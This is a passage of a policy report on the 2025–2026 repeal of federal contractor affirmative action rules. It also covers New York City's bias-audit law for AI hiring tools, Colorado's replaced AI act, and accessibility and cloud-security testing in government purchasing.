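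OFCCP's argument is stronger. Even if Congress had approved the order in 1972, approving an existing program is different from requiring every later president to continue it.

### The equal-protection argument

When the government classifies people by race, courts apply "strict scrutiny". The government must show that it has a compelling purpose and that its method is narrowly tailored to that purpose. The Supreme Court applied this test to a federal contracting program in 1995 and used it in *Students for Fair Admissions* in 2023 to strike down race-conscious university admissions.

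The regulations forbade quotas and preferences, so contractors' goals did not obviously classify anyone, but OFCCP argued that in practice the goals pushed employers to hire by race. Only contractors with a shortfall had to act and risked an inspector's questions. Since fiscal year 2020, OFCCP had issued more than 40 notices of violation to contractors that had not analyzed their employment of minorities or had not acted on a shortfall, even where it did not allege discrimination. OFCCP relied heavily on a 1998 case in which a federal appeals court applied strict scrutiny to hiring rules for broadcasters, reasoning that no rational firm "welcomes a government audit".

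If strict scrutiny applies, the old rules are hard to defend. Courts accept remedying specific, identified discrimination as a compelling purpose, but the government had never shown such discrimination by contractors nationwide. OFCCP added that officials had not considered race-neutral alternatives and that the requirement had no end date. It also objected that the rules grouped all minorities together, so a contractor that had excluded Black workers could meet its goal by hiring other minorities. GAO had criticized this grouping in 1995 because it could hide discrimination, so the objection came from supporters of stronger rules as well as supporters of weaker ones.

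For contrast, OFCCP pointed to the Philadelphia Plan of 1969, which set goals for six construction trades in the Philadelphia area after officials found that unions had been excluding minority workers. A federal appeals court upheld that plan in 1971, though the challengers had not raised equal protection. Courts apply a less demanding test to classifications by sex, and OFCCP concluded only that the goals for women were probably unconstitutional.

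Civil rights groups disputed the premise. The National Women's Law Center and its allies told OFCCP that contractors only had to identify gaps and take steps to understand the barriers behind them. The National Partnership for Women & Families, an advocacy group, argued that the 2023 ruling applies only to higher education. A coalition of ninety organizations noted that the Supreme Court still allows race-based action in some circumstances. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Affirmative Action Law* (2015) partly supports them. It recounts that in the 1995 case the Court denied that strict scrutiny is always fatal to a government program and accepted that government may respond to the lingering effects of discrimination.

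The claim that the 2023 ruling applies only to universities is weak, because the Court had already applied strict scrutiny to contracting. The groups have a stronger argument when they question whether the goals really made employers hire by race. A lawyer for contractors told OFCCP that several dozen large companies were just "hitting the numbers". If that had been typical, researchers should have found large effects on hiring. But Amano-Patiño and colleagues found none from the plan requirement after 2001, and Leonard found that contractors in the 1970s fell far short of their goals. Some firms may have favored minority applicants without changing their totals, so these studies can't rule out preferences. But they make it unlikely that the goals generally worked as quotas, and they count just as much against commenters' claims that the rules opened jobs.

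### A new risk for companies that keep their goals

OFCCP also argued that the goals conflicted with Title VII. The Supreme Court has let employers adopt voluntary, temporary plans to correct a clear imbalance in traditionally segregated jobs. In OFCCP's view, contractors' plans did not qualify, because the government required them, they did not depend on such an imbalance, and they had continued for half a century.

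This reasoning could affect companies that still use the old methods. The EEOC withdrew its protective policy on approved plans in July 2026. Some courts also treat an invalid affirmative action plan as direct evidence of discrimination if the employer followed it in making a decision. Miller found that workplaces kept increasing the Black share of their employees after their contracts ended, but those workplaces faced much less legal risk for continuing than companies do now. Companies now have a reason to drop numerical goals, though not the wider recruiting and better screening that Miller thinks produced the gains.

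The tests employers used to check their own screening are also in doubt. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule, adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII.

### What a president can require through contracts

McFadden, writing for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, argues mainly that Johnson gave the labor secretary a power that no president had. Defenders of the order usually cite the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act, the purchasing statute that courts accepted in the 1970s as a basis for it. McFadden replies that the act is meant to make the purchasing system efficient, not the contractors, and that it does not mention employment discrimination. McFadden relies on *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), in which the Supreme Court called the origins of the order's authority "somewhat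 obscure". But that case concerned a rule on disclosing contractors' records, and the Court suggested that the act might support a ban on discrimination.

OFCCP took a position between McFadden's and that of the old order's defenders. It accepted that the purchasing act can support a contract clause against discrimination if the clause covers work done under the contract and the penalty is cancellation or debarment, but concluded that the act cannot support numerical goals or OFCCP's own proceedings to recover back pay for workers. OFCCP argued that Congress would have had to authorize the old rules clearly because they reached so many workers, including people who did no government work. Until 2016, OFCCP had not cited any statute as authority for a regulation under the order. No commenter defended the purchasing act as authority for the regulations.

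The distinction is convenient for the administration, which uses the same act to support its own contractor clauses. It also suggests how a president might defend an order requiring bias audits, since a test of the system an agency is buying is more closely connected to the purchase than a rule about a company's whole workforce. But OFCCP also says that any new nondiscrimination requirement must benefit purchasing by more than the compliance costs contractors pass on to the government, so supporters of audits would need evidence that audits meet that standard.

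### What the repeal saves and what workers lose

OFCCP estimates that the repeal saves contractors $996 million a year, or about $31 for each of the 32 million people they employ. About 96% of the saving comes from reduced recordkeeping by suppliers and service firms. OFCCP assumed that an establishment with an existing plan spent 47 hours a year updating it and another 47 maintaining it, at $99 an hour, or roughly $9,300 a year. Associated Builders and Contractors, a trade group, told OFCCP that such costs fell hardest on small firms and kept some of them from bidding.

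The total also includes $17.4 million a year in settlements, which is a saving for contractors but not for the country, because most of the money would have gone to workers. McFadden makes a similar mistake in describing settlements as a transfer from companies to the federal government. His complaint that companies often settled just to end an investigation is more plausible, since cases took years and contractors had to pay lawyers and statisticians throughout.

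Opponents of the repeal fear that more discrimination will go unnoticed. Rejected applicants seldom know why an employer turned them down, but OFCCP could inspect a contractor's records without waiting for a complaint. The National Partnership for Women & Families' *Legislative Recommendations for Anti-discrimination and Equal Employment Opportunity Requirements in Federal Contracting* (2026) reports that in fiscal year 2024 OFCCP settled 33 discrimination cases for $12.1 million. The money went to 9,679 workers, an average of about $1,250 each.

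Some workers also lost protections that Title VII does not provide. Title VII does not apply to employers with fewer than 15 workers, while the order covered even very small firms with more than $10,000 in contracts. The order also protected employees who discussed their pay. Labor law gives many workers a similar right, but it excludes supervisors and farm workers.

OFCCP answered that Title VII and state laws still apply, and that it had reviewed fewer than 2% of contractors a year and found discrimination in only 3% of cases. These figures suggest that the repeal ended a program that found little discrimination, but they don't show how much existed, because OFCCP had never been good at choosing which firms to review.

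### Disability and veterans

Section 503 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 requires contractors to take affirmative action to employ people with disabilities. The Vietnam Era Veterans' Readjustment Assistance Act of 1974 (VEVRAA) creates a similar duty toward certain veterans. Trump could not revoke either by executive order. The table compares the three sets of duties in late 2026.

| | Race and sex | Disability | Veterans |
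|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Executive order, 1965 | Statute, 1973 | Statute, 1974 |
| Smallest contract covered | Was about $10,000, never adjusted | About $20,000, adjusted for inflation | $200,000, adjusted for inflation |
| Yearly written plan | Ended | Continues | Continues |
| Numerical benchmark | Ended | Ended | Continues |
| Duty to ask applicants about their status | Ended | Ended | Continues |

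The disability duty remained, but the government removed the part that was easiest to measure. In 2013 OFCCP set a goal for people with disabilities to make up 7% of each job group, and required contractors to invite applicants and employees to disclose a disability. OFCCP's *Modifications to the Regulations Implementing Section 503 of the Rehabilitation Act* (2026) removed the goal, the invitations and the related data collection from 21 September.

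One practical reason was that the disability duty had its own statute but depended on rules under the 1965 order, which had no statute of its own. Contractors were supposed to measure disability within the job groups they had drawn up under that order, and after the revocation they no longer had to draw up those groups.

The main legal reason was the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990, which forbids employers to ask job applicants whether they have a disability. OFCCP now argues that inviting applicants to disclose a disability counts as asking, even if they can decline to answer. The EEOC's guidance had treated these invitations as lawful where Section 503 required them, and congressional reports on the ADA suggest that lawmakers intended this. OFCCP rejected both and relied on the ADA's wording, which contains no such exception.

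Courts had accepted OFCCP's earlier reading of the statute. White reports in *Federal Judge Upholds Federal Contractor Affirmative Action Regulations* that a federal judge upheld the 7% goal in March 2014. An appeals court agreed later that year, relying on the *Chevron* doctrine, which required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The 2014 rulings no longer protect the goal, because the Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024 and OFCCP now reads the statute differently.

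People who work on disability disagree about how much this matters. A commenter with a disability told OFCCP that companies treated the goal as a "box-checking exercise" and that many employees hid their disabilities because they feared stigma. If many did hide them, the figures were unreliable. Charles-Edouard Catherine of the National Organization on Disability called the goal and the data essential, and expects people with disabilities to have fewer job opportunities without them.

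The veterans' rules hardly changed. Contractors must still invite applicants to identify themselves as protected veterans, list openings with state employment services, compare their hiring with a benchmark and file yearly reports, according to Berkshire Associates' *DOL Rescinds EO 11246 Regulations and Updates VEVRAA and Section 503 Regulations* (2026). The statute requires the job listings and the reports. The benchmark comes from a regulation, as the 7% disability goal did, so its legal form does not explain why it survived. Asking about military service raises no problem under the ADA, but OFCCP also objected that the disability goal tempted employers to use quotas, and that objection applies equally to the veterans' benchmark. The benchmark most likely survived because no administration has wanted to remove it.

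*OFCCP Compliance Review*, a guide for contractors, reports that OFCCP paused its work in January 2025 and resumed enforcing the disability and veterans statutes in July. OFCCP's future is uncertain because no statute requires it to exist and both Trump administrations have proposed abolishing it. McFadden wants the labor secretary to transfer its two remaining duties to other offices and close it.

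The disability rules suggest that a statute requiring bias audits should specify what the audit must measure. Congress required "affirmative action" for people with disabilities without defining the term, which allowed one administration to add a numerical goal and another to remove it.

### The same clause for the opposite purpose

In March 2026 Trump used the contract clause against the kind of program that the old order had encouraged. Executive Order 14398 requires contractors to promise not to engage in "racially discriminatory DEI activities" (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion). It defines these as disparate treatment (treating people differently because of their race or ethnicity) in areas such as hiring, promotion, training and the choice of suppliers. The promise covers activities connected with the contract. Contractors must open their records on request, and those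 that break the promise can lose their contracts or be debarred.

The National Women's Law Center points out in *The March 26, 2026 Executive Order on Federal Contractors* that the old order also prohibited disparate treatment by race. But the new one doesn't require contractors to analyze their workforces or look for barriers. It also brings in the False Claims Act, a fraud law that allows whistleblowers to sue on the government's behalf and courts to triple the damages. A contractor that makes a false promise could therefore lose far more than OFCCP usually recovered.

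Winning such a case would still be difficult. The government or the whistleblower would have to prove that the contractor knew its promise was false, or recklessly ignored the truth, and that the promise affected the decision to award the contract. The order states that it does, but the National Women's Law Center argues that courts will also weigh other evidence. The center advises companies to review their programs and keep the lawful ones, such as recruiting more widely and collecting data on applicants. Some companies may drop even these because defending them in court would cost more.

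On 20 April 2026 a coalition that included the National Association of Diversity Officers in Higher Education challenged the order in a federal court in Maryland. The coalition argues that the order violates freedom of speech and exceeds the president's powers. The case was still pending when the center published its guide, before the July deadline for changing existing contracts.

Courts had already blocked similar promises that federal agencies demanded in 2025, including one the Labor Department tried to enforce under Executive Order 14173. Judges found them vague, restrictive of speech, or contrary to the laws that provided the money. Many of those cases involved grants. The March order applies only to contracts and defines what it forbids more precisely, so it may be harder to defeat in court.

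### The proposal to write the old order into law

On 11 June 2026, Equal Rights Advocates, The 75 Million Project and the National Partnership for Women & Families published recommendations asking Congress to turn the old order into a statute. They also want a future president to restore the order, but acknowledge that another president could then revoke it again.

The groups concede that the old rules had faults. Contractors could define job groups so broadly that shortfalls disappeared, and OFCCP paid more attention to whether a plan existed than to whether it helped. They also object to counting all minorities together. They would replace separate plans for each workplace with company-wide analysis and standard data reports, and would raise the basic threshold from $10,000 to $50,000, with regular adjustments for inflation.

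The report also proposes stronger enforcement, and Colosimo lists the main changes in *New Report Urges for the Codification and Expansion of EO 11246*. Agencies would have to consult OFCCP before awarding a contract, and a contractor would have to undergo a review before receiving one worth $10 million or more. OFCCP could subpoena records, sue in federal court and withhold payments, and workers could bring their own lawsuits. Colosimo, who writes for a consulting firm that advises employers on compliance, expects the recommendations to serve as a plan for a future administration and warns contractors against dismantling their compliance systems.

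A statute would answer the objection that Congress never authorized the program, and no president could revoke it alone. The equal-protection objection would remain, because the Constitution also binds Congress and the groups still want benchmarks based on race and sex. They cite Kurtulus's two studies as evidence that the old order worked, although the one on overall employment found only tiny average gains. A court applying strict scrutiny would want proof of discrimination in particular industries, which those studies do not provide. The data reports and the reviews before large contracts would probably be easier to defend, since an employer can comply with them without aiming for a particular mix of workers.

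## What happened when employers were told to audit hiring software

OFCCP asked contractors about AI only in the last seventeen months of Executive Order 11246. New York City went further in July 2023, when it began requiring employers to publish an independent bias audit of their hiring software every year. Few employers published one, the published audits missed much of what matters, and the city did little to check compliance. Colorado passed a law with broader duties in 2024 and replaced it in 2026, before it took effect.

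### OFCCP's questions about hiring tools

OFCCP opened each compliance review with a letter listing the documents a contractor had to produce. From 24 August 2023, Item 21 on that list required suppliers and service firms to explain how they recruited, screened and hired, including any use of "artificial intelligence, algorithms, automated systems or other technology-based selection procedures". Kelley, Gokturk and colleagues report in *OFCCP Preparing to Scrutinize Federal Contractors’ Use of AI Hiring Tools* that OFCCP asked about these tools because they might give women and minority candidates lower ratings or exclude people with disabilities. Since 2019 the agency had treated games and video interviews scored by AI as selection tests, but it had never before asked about them in its opening letter.

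Employers' lawyers complained that Item 21 did not define AI. Craig Leen, who ran OFCCP during the first Trump administration, told Bloomberg Law that contractors might worry about getting in trouble for not mentioning an Excel spreadsheet. David Cohen of DCI Consulting, a firm that audits hiring tools, thought OFCCP had kept the wording vague to give itself "more wiggle room".

Kelley and colleagues also argue that the question had little value. If a contractor's hiring figures showed no disparity, OFCCP had no reason to ask about its software, and if they did show one, OFCCP could already demand an explanation. That is fair for a single contractor, but if forty contractors used the same screening product, OFCCP could have identified it from their answers. A gap too small to distinguish from chance at any one firm might then have been clear in their combined figures.

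In April 2024 OFCCP added guidance for contractors on hiring software. They had to keep records on their AI systems and answer the agency's questions about them, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Department of Labor Publishes Guidelines Addressing Use of AI* (2024). Only if a system had an adverse impact did the contractor have to validate it like any other selection test, which included explaining the business need, arranging bias audits and looking for a less discriminatory alternative. The guidance also advised contractors to make sure that vendors' systems underwent regular independent audits.

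The laws OFCCP enforced put no separate duty on vendors, so a contractor could be liable for software whose workings its vendor treated as a trade secret. OFCCP responded by having contractors require access to records in their vendor contracts, which is easier for a large defense company than for a firm with sixty employees.

Both measures lost most of their legal basis in January 2025, when Trump revoked Executive Order 11246 and the Biden administration's AI order, which the guidance had built on. OFCCP could still use the disability statute to ask whether screening software shuts out disabled applicants, but it no longer had authority to make contractors validate a tool because of its effects by race or sex. OFCCP was reviewing fewer than 2% of contractors a year, so Item 21 reached at most about 3% of them before Trump revoked Executive Order 11246.

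Title VII still applies to contractors' hiring tools. Former EEOC chair Burrows (2026) writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the law's ban on disparate impact is one of the few existing ways to hold employers accountable for these tools, and that the Trump administration is attacking that protection.

### What New York City required

The New York City Council passed Local Law 144 in 2021. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules, delayed the start twice and began enforcement on 5 July 2023. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer or employment agency may not use an automated tool to make hiring or promotion decisions unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received certain notices.

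The employer must commission the audit, even though most employers lease these tools from vendors. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) explains that the city has power over employers within its borders but not over software companies based elsewhere. The auditor must be an expert with no financial stake in the company or the audit's outcome, but the employer chooses and pays the auditor.

For a tool that passes or rejects candidates, the audit reports the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. For a tool that gives scores, the audit replaces the selection rate with the share of each group scoring above the median. The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

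The law lets an employer keep using the tool regardless of the audit results. It requires only that the employer publish the figures, and it gives no guidance on what to do about a low ratio. Supporters expected publicity to discourage the use of biased tools, because applicants could avoid biased employers and employers would prefer fairer products.

Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or up to $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. The law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one job posting or one applicant. Wright and colleagues write that enforcement depends on complaints, and that the law gives DCWP no power to start its own investigations and job seekers no right to sue under it.

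### Employers that decided the law did not cover them

DCWP's rules cover a tool only if it uses machine learning to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. This means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers buy the same software and combine its score with other factors, using weights that nobody outside either company can see. If the first gives the score 34% of the weight and gives experience and an interview 33% each, it needs an audit. If the second gives the interview 34% and the score 33%, it does not.

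In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for audits and notices as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of the 391 employers, 267 were advertising jobs in New York City. The searches and a follow-up survey found audits from 14 of those 267 (5%) and notices from 12 (4%). Across all 391 employers, there were 18 audits and 13 notices.

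The low numbers do not prove that employers were breaking the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, may have decided its tool falls outside the definition, or may have posted the audit somewhere hard to find. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider cannot tell whether an employer that posts no audit is obeying the law. When they and Consumer Reports contacted employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that the law did not require it to.

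A 2022 survey cited by Bloomberg Law found that nearly one in four organizations used AI somewhere in personnel work. At that rate, about 65 of the 267 employers would have used it, more than four times the number with audits. Some would have used it only for tasks the law does not cover, such as scheduling interviews. But Cornell graduates' employers are often large companies, which are probably more likely than average to use such software, so noncompliance probably explains part of the gap.

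Several auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) described clients whose tools were covered by the law and who bought audits but declined to publish them. Interviewees also thought that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, had impact ratios below four-fifths. Yet only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues collected were that low. Employers with good results were probably more willing to publish.

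Employers had a legal reason to be selective about which results they published. A rejected applicant can use a low ratio on a company's website as evidence in a discrimination suit, and no federal agency had promised to protect employers that published one. A company's lawyers could reasonably advise it to risk the city's fine rather than publish. Any rule that makes companies publish their own bad results needs to deal with this, either by limiting how others can use the results or by raising the penalty for not publishing.

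Other employers gave up the software. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found some that were avoiding automated tools even though the city was not enforcing the law. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. It is hard to say whether applicants gained from this, because human recruiters discriminate too and no law makes employers publish recruiters' impact ratios.

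### Audits that measured too little

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of the audits themselves. The researchers, some from the American Civil Liberties Union, spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering tools from 22 vendors. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published one.

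In 53% of these audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Wright and colleagues found only nine out of 386 below 0.8, but that is a count of individual ratios. A full audit can contain 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and fourteen for combinations of the two. If each has a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, as in the earlier study, then 1 − 0.977²³, or about 41%, of audits will contain at least one. The ratios in an audit aren't independent, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that the two samples were not very different. Because an audit contains so many ratios, an employer can say truthfully that almost all of them were fine even when one is a warning sign.

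The share of each group that scores above the median is a poor measure, because few employers interview half of their applicants. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, each group's scores follow a bell curve of the same width, and the men's average is a quarter of a standard deviation higher.

| Outcome | Men | Women | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above the median | 550 | 450 | 0.82 |
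| Score in the top tenth | 122 | 78 | 0.64 |

Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish the impact ratio of 0.82, but if the employer interviews only the top tenth of applicants, the ratio that applies to them is 0.64. An audit has to use the cutoff that the buyer will use, and a vendor that commissions a single test for all its customers may not know that cutoff.

Missing data caused more trouble. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered those who had. Gerchick and colleagues calculated the range in which a group's true selection rate could fall. If *a* applicants are known to belong to the group, the tool selected *s* of them, and *x* more applicants are of unknown group, the true rate lies between *s* / (*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*a* + *x*).

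For example, a tool passes 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.8, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If those 50 were all women and the tool rejected them all, women's pass rate would be 40 out of 150, or 27%, and the ratio would be 0.53. If the tool passed them all, the ratio would be 1.2. On this calculation, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to come from a single group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants were divided among groups as the known ones were, the figure fell to 28%, which is still too high for a published ratio to be reassuring.

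Many audits did not describe the employer that published them. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can publish an audit containing little or none of its own data. Gerchick and colleagues found that several companies' audits of tools from the vendor HireVue had many identical figures and probably came from the same analyses. This may be legal, but job seekers learn almost nothing about the employer from such an audit.

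An auditor may also use "test data" if there isn't enough historical data, and 16% of the reports did. The city's rules defined test data only as anything that wasn't historical data. In some cases the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, which will produce similar rates for every group however biased the tool is. An agency that audits a new system before buying it will have no records of its own use, so it will depend on test data or on other customers' records.

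*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) traces such problems to choices the city left to auditors, including how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. For instance, an auditor could leave out certain time periods as long as the report disclosed this. Often neither the employer nor its auditor could examine the vendor's model or the data used to build it.

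Auditors calculated impact ratios differently because they disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. By definition an impact ratio cannot exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits included at least one that did. One auditor gave tools a "passed" verdict even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown, and the researchers found no audit in which that firm had failed a tool.

Even a flawless audit under Local Law 144 would not cover age or disability, or measure how often the tool rejects people who could have done the job. Groves and colleagues also studied public comments on the rules and found that industry lobbying helped shape the definition of a covered tool and the short list of protected groups.

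### A city agency that waited for complaints

Applicants rarely know that software has screened them, so a system that depends on their complaints will receive few. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published their study in 2024. A year later, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of DCWP's work between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance checks, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). 100 Percent Bronx (2025), a local news blog that reprinted the Comptroller's summary, adds that DCWP had particular trouble finding violations where an employer had neither disclosed its use of AI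 nor posted an audit.

DCWP had examined 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same group, according to the website AI Audits USA. Those violations are unproven, and the definition of a covered tool leaves much open to argument. But a shortage of complaints cannot explain the difference, because both teams were looking at the same companies. The difference also suggests that some of the silence Wright and colleagues could not interpret was real noncompliance.

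DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that DCWP promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who took office in January 2026, then appointed Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, to run DCWP and gave it more money, more staff and a research division. Its early priorities were hidden fees, subscriptions and delivery workers' pay. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (April 2026), a detailed guide to those priorities, does not mention Local Law 144.

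By the fall DCWP was paying more attention to AI. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that Levine's strategy emphasized enforcing laws the city already had. WilmerHale's November alert, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now and notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas. If that power applies to this law, DCWP could use it to ask silent employers what software they use. New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees. The 2023 rules remain in place, so better enforcement would produce more audits of the same limited kind.

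### What the published audits taught

The case for Local Law 144 is that other cities can learn from it as the first law of its kind. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, analyzed published audits, identified good practices and built software to run the required tests. They also listed problems for other cities to avoid, including unreliable data, poorly chosen metrics and the omission of some groups. Both work for Eticas, which does this kind of auditing, so they have an interest in more such laws. But their criticisms largely match those of Gerchick and colleagues, who don't sell audits.

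Wright and colleagues are critical of the law but credit it with creating a market for auditors and making more information about these tools public. Vendors published 5 of the 19 audit reports the researchers found in the month after the law took effect, even though the law did not require vendors to publish audits. They presumably thought an audit would help them sell to employers, which is some support for the idea that customers' demands can influence software makers.

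Publication also let outsiders discover how weak the audits were. Contractors under the old order kept their affirmative action plans on file for inspectors, and for most of its history outsiders could not review those plans the way Gerchick and colleagues reviewed 116 audits. The trouble they had led them to recommend that employers send every audit to the enforcing agency, which would post them all in one place in a standard, machine-readable format. They also want old audits to stay available, because some employers replaced last year's audit with the new one at the same web address.

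It is less clear that vendors learned to make fairer tools. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the new reports used data from the same period as the old ones, and many did not identify the version of the tool. A better ratio in the second year could have come from a better product, a different group of applicants or a new choice of data.

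### Colorado's duty, replaced before it began

Colorado's 2024 law avoided one weakness of New York's by requiring both the companies that developed "high-risk" AI systems and those that used them to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. It also required annual impact assessments, which would have applied well beyond hiring but were not independent bias audits.

None of those duties took effect. The legislature moved the starting date from 1 February to 30 June 2026, then passed a replacement within nine days of its introduction in May, according to Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout*. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May. *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) attributes the change to complaints from industry and the federal government that the first law was too prescriptive. *Colorado Enacts Law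 Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (Goodwin, 2026) adds that the replacement followed a bipartisan committee's recommendations.

Colorado's new law covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people in areas such as employment, housing, education and lending. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) says it drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It also drops the requirement for impact assessments. Companies must instead disclose their use of these tools and keep records, and the attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned in May that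 a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could delay it.

The replacement kept one useful idea, which is that a court can divide liability between the developer and the user according to fault when an automated tool leads to unlawful discrimination. The law also voids contract terms that would shield either of them from the consequences of its own violations, as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler explains. OFCCP's guidance and Local Law 144 both left the customer responsible for a product it might not be able to inspect. Colorado's rule gives the vendor a reason to test its product, even though no one requires it to.

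Colorado's experience also shows that passing a statute does not guarantee a testing duty will last. Large employers defended Executive Order 11246 in 1985 partly because they had already organized their personnel departments around it. By contrast, companies had two years to prepare for Colorado's duty and lobby against it, and none had yet built its business around complying.

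## Accessibility and security tests required of technology sold to government

Federal agencies set tests for the technology they buy long before New York City required audits of hiring software. Their experience suggests that even a clear technical standard achieves little when buyers accept a seller's word that a product meets it. Independent testing of cloud services has continued since 2011, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022. But the Defense Department suspended a similar plan for its contractors in July 2026, citing the cost and a shortage of testers.

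The table compares the three mandates as they stood in late 2026. Section 508 covers access for people with disabilities, FedRAMP covers the security of cloud services, and the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) covers the security of defense contractors.

| | Section 508 | FedRAMP | CMMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Statute | White House policy, then a 2022 statute | Statute calling for a framework; regulations that set the tests |
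| Who tests | Usually the vendor | An accredited outside assessor | Mostly the contractor, while outside assessment is suspended |
| What the buyer sees | The vendor's report on its own product | The assessor's findings and the service's security file | The contractor's certification level |

Section 508 and FedRAMP apply to the product or service that an agency buys, as an AI bias audit would. CMMC is less similar because it tests the computer systems where a contractor keeps government information.

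### Accessibility: vendors report on their own products

Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to make their technology accessible to people with disabilities, whether they build it or buy it. The same law sets out contractors' duty to employ people with disabilities. The U.S. Access Board, a federal agency, writes the technical standards. One standard requires a text description of each image on a web page, so that software can read it aloud to a blind user. The legal duty falls on the agency, not the vendor, so it affects vendors only through what agencies ask for and refuse to buy.

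Before an award, a vendor normally gives the agency an Accessibility Conformance Report, which states how fully the product meets each part of the standard. The vendor usually completes this report itself. An agency can also test the product, but many don't.

The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, surveys compliance each year. Its *FY 2025 Section 508 Assessment Report* gives 60 agencies an average score of 1.96 out of 5 for how well their technology meets the standards. GSA's *Accessibility Conformance Outcomes* shows that 35 of them scored 2 or below and only eight scored above 4.

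Agencies did much better at writing the requirement into their purchases (an average score of 3.44) than at testing products and fixing faults (2.00). Fewer than 30% almost always checked that the technology a vendor delivered met the standards, and about half did not routinely test their technology. The common faults were elementary, such as missing image descriptions and text too faint to read, so the difficulty of the standards doesn't explain the gap.

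The average was 1.74 the year before, according to GSA's *Compliance Dimension*, but GSA has since changed its questions, so the rise is not evidence of progress. Federal News Network's *Five takeaways from GSA’s latest Section 508 assessment* reports that in fiscal year 2024 only 23% of the government's most visited public websites fully met the standards. Section 508 has remained law through many presidencies, but most agencies still do not comply with it.

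The scores also have a flaw that would affect any ranking of AI audits. GSA found that agencies that test more of their technology tend to report lower conformance. Suppose one agency tests its ten best products and nine pass, while another tests 100 products and 60 pass. The first reports 90% and the second 60%, although the second has found 40 products to fix and the first may not know about most of its faults. Penalizing low scores therefore gives agencies and vendors a reason to test less.

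GSA now wants agencies to check vendors' claims and enforce their contracts. It has also asked Congress to require agencies to get independent confirmation that their most heavily used public services are accessible. GSA has built, but not yet opened, a shared collection of vendors' conformance reports, which should save agencies from repeating each other's checks. But unless someone tests the products, the collection could just as easily spread an inaccurate report to more buyers.

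### Cloud security: one outside assessment for many agencies

A cloud service runs on the vendor's computers, so an agency that uses one trusts the vendor with government data. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) began in 2011 as a White House policy for checking these services. The vendor hires an accredited assessor, who tests the service against a catalog of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An agency then reads the results and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. This check must come before the agency puts data into the service, though the agency may already have signed a contract.

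Other agencies can reuse the same assessment, so under FedRAMP a vendor can sell a service to ten agencies after one assessment instead of ten. The 2022 law strengthened this by requiring agencies to presume that an existing assessment is adequate. Reuse gives vendors a commercial reason to want the test, whereas contractors never had such a reason to want a compliance review under Executive Order 11246.

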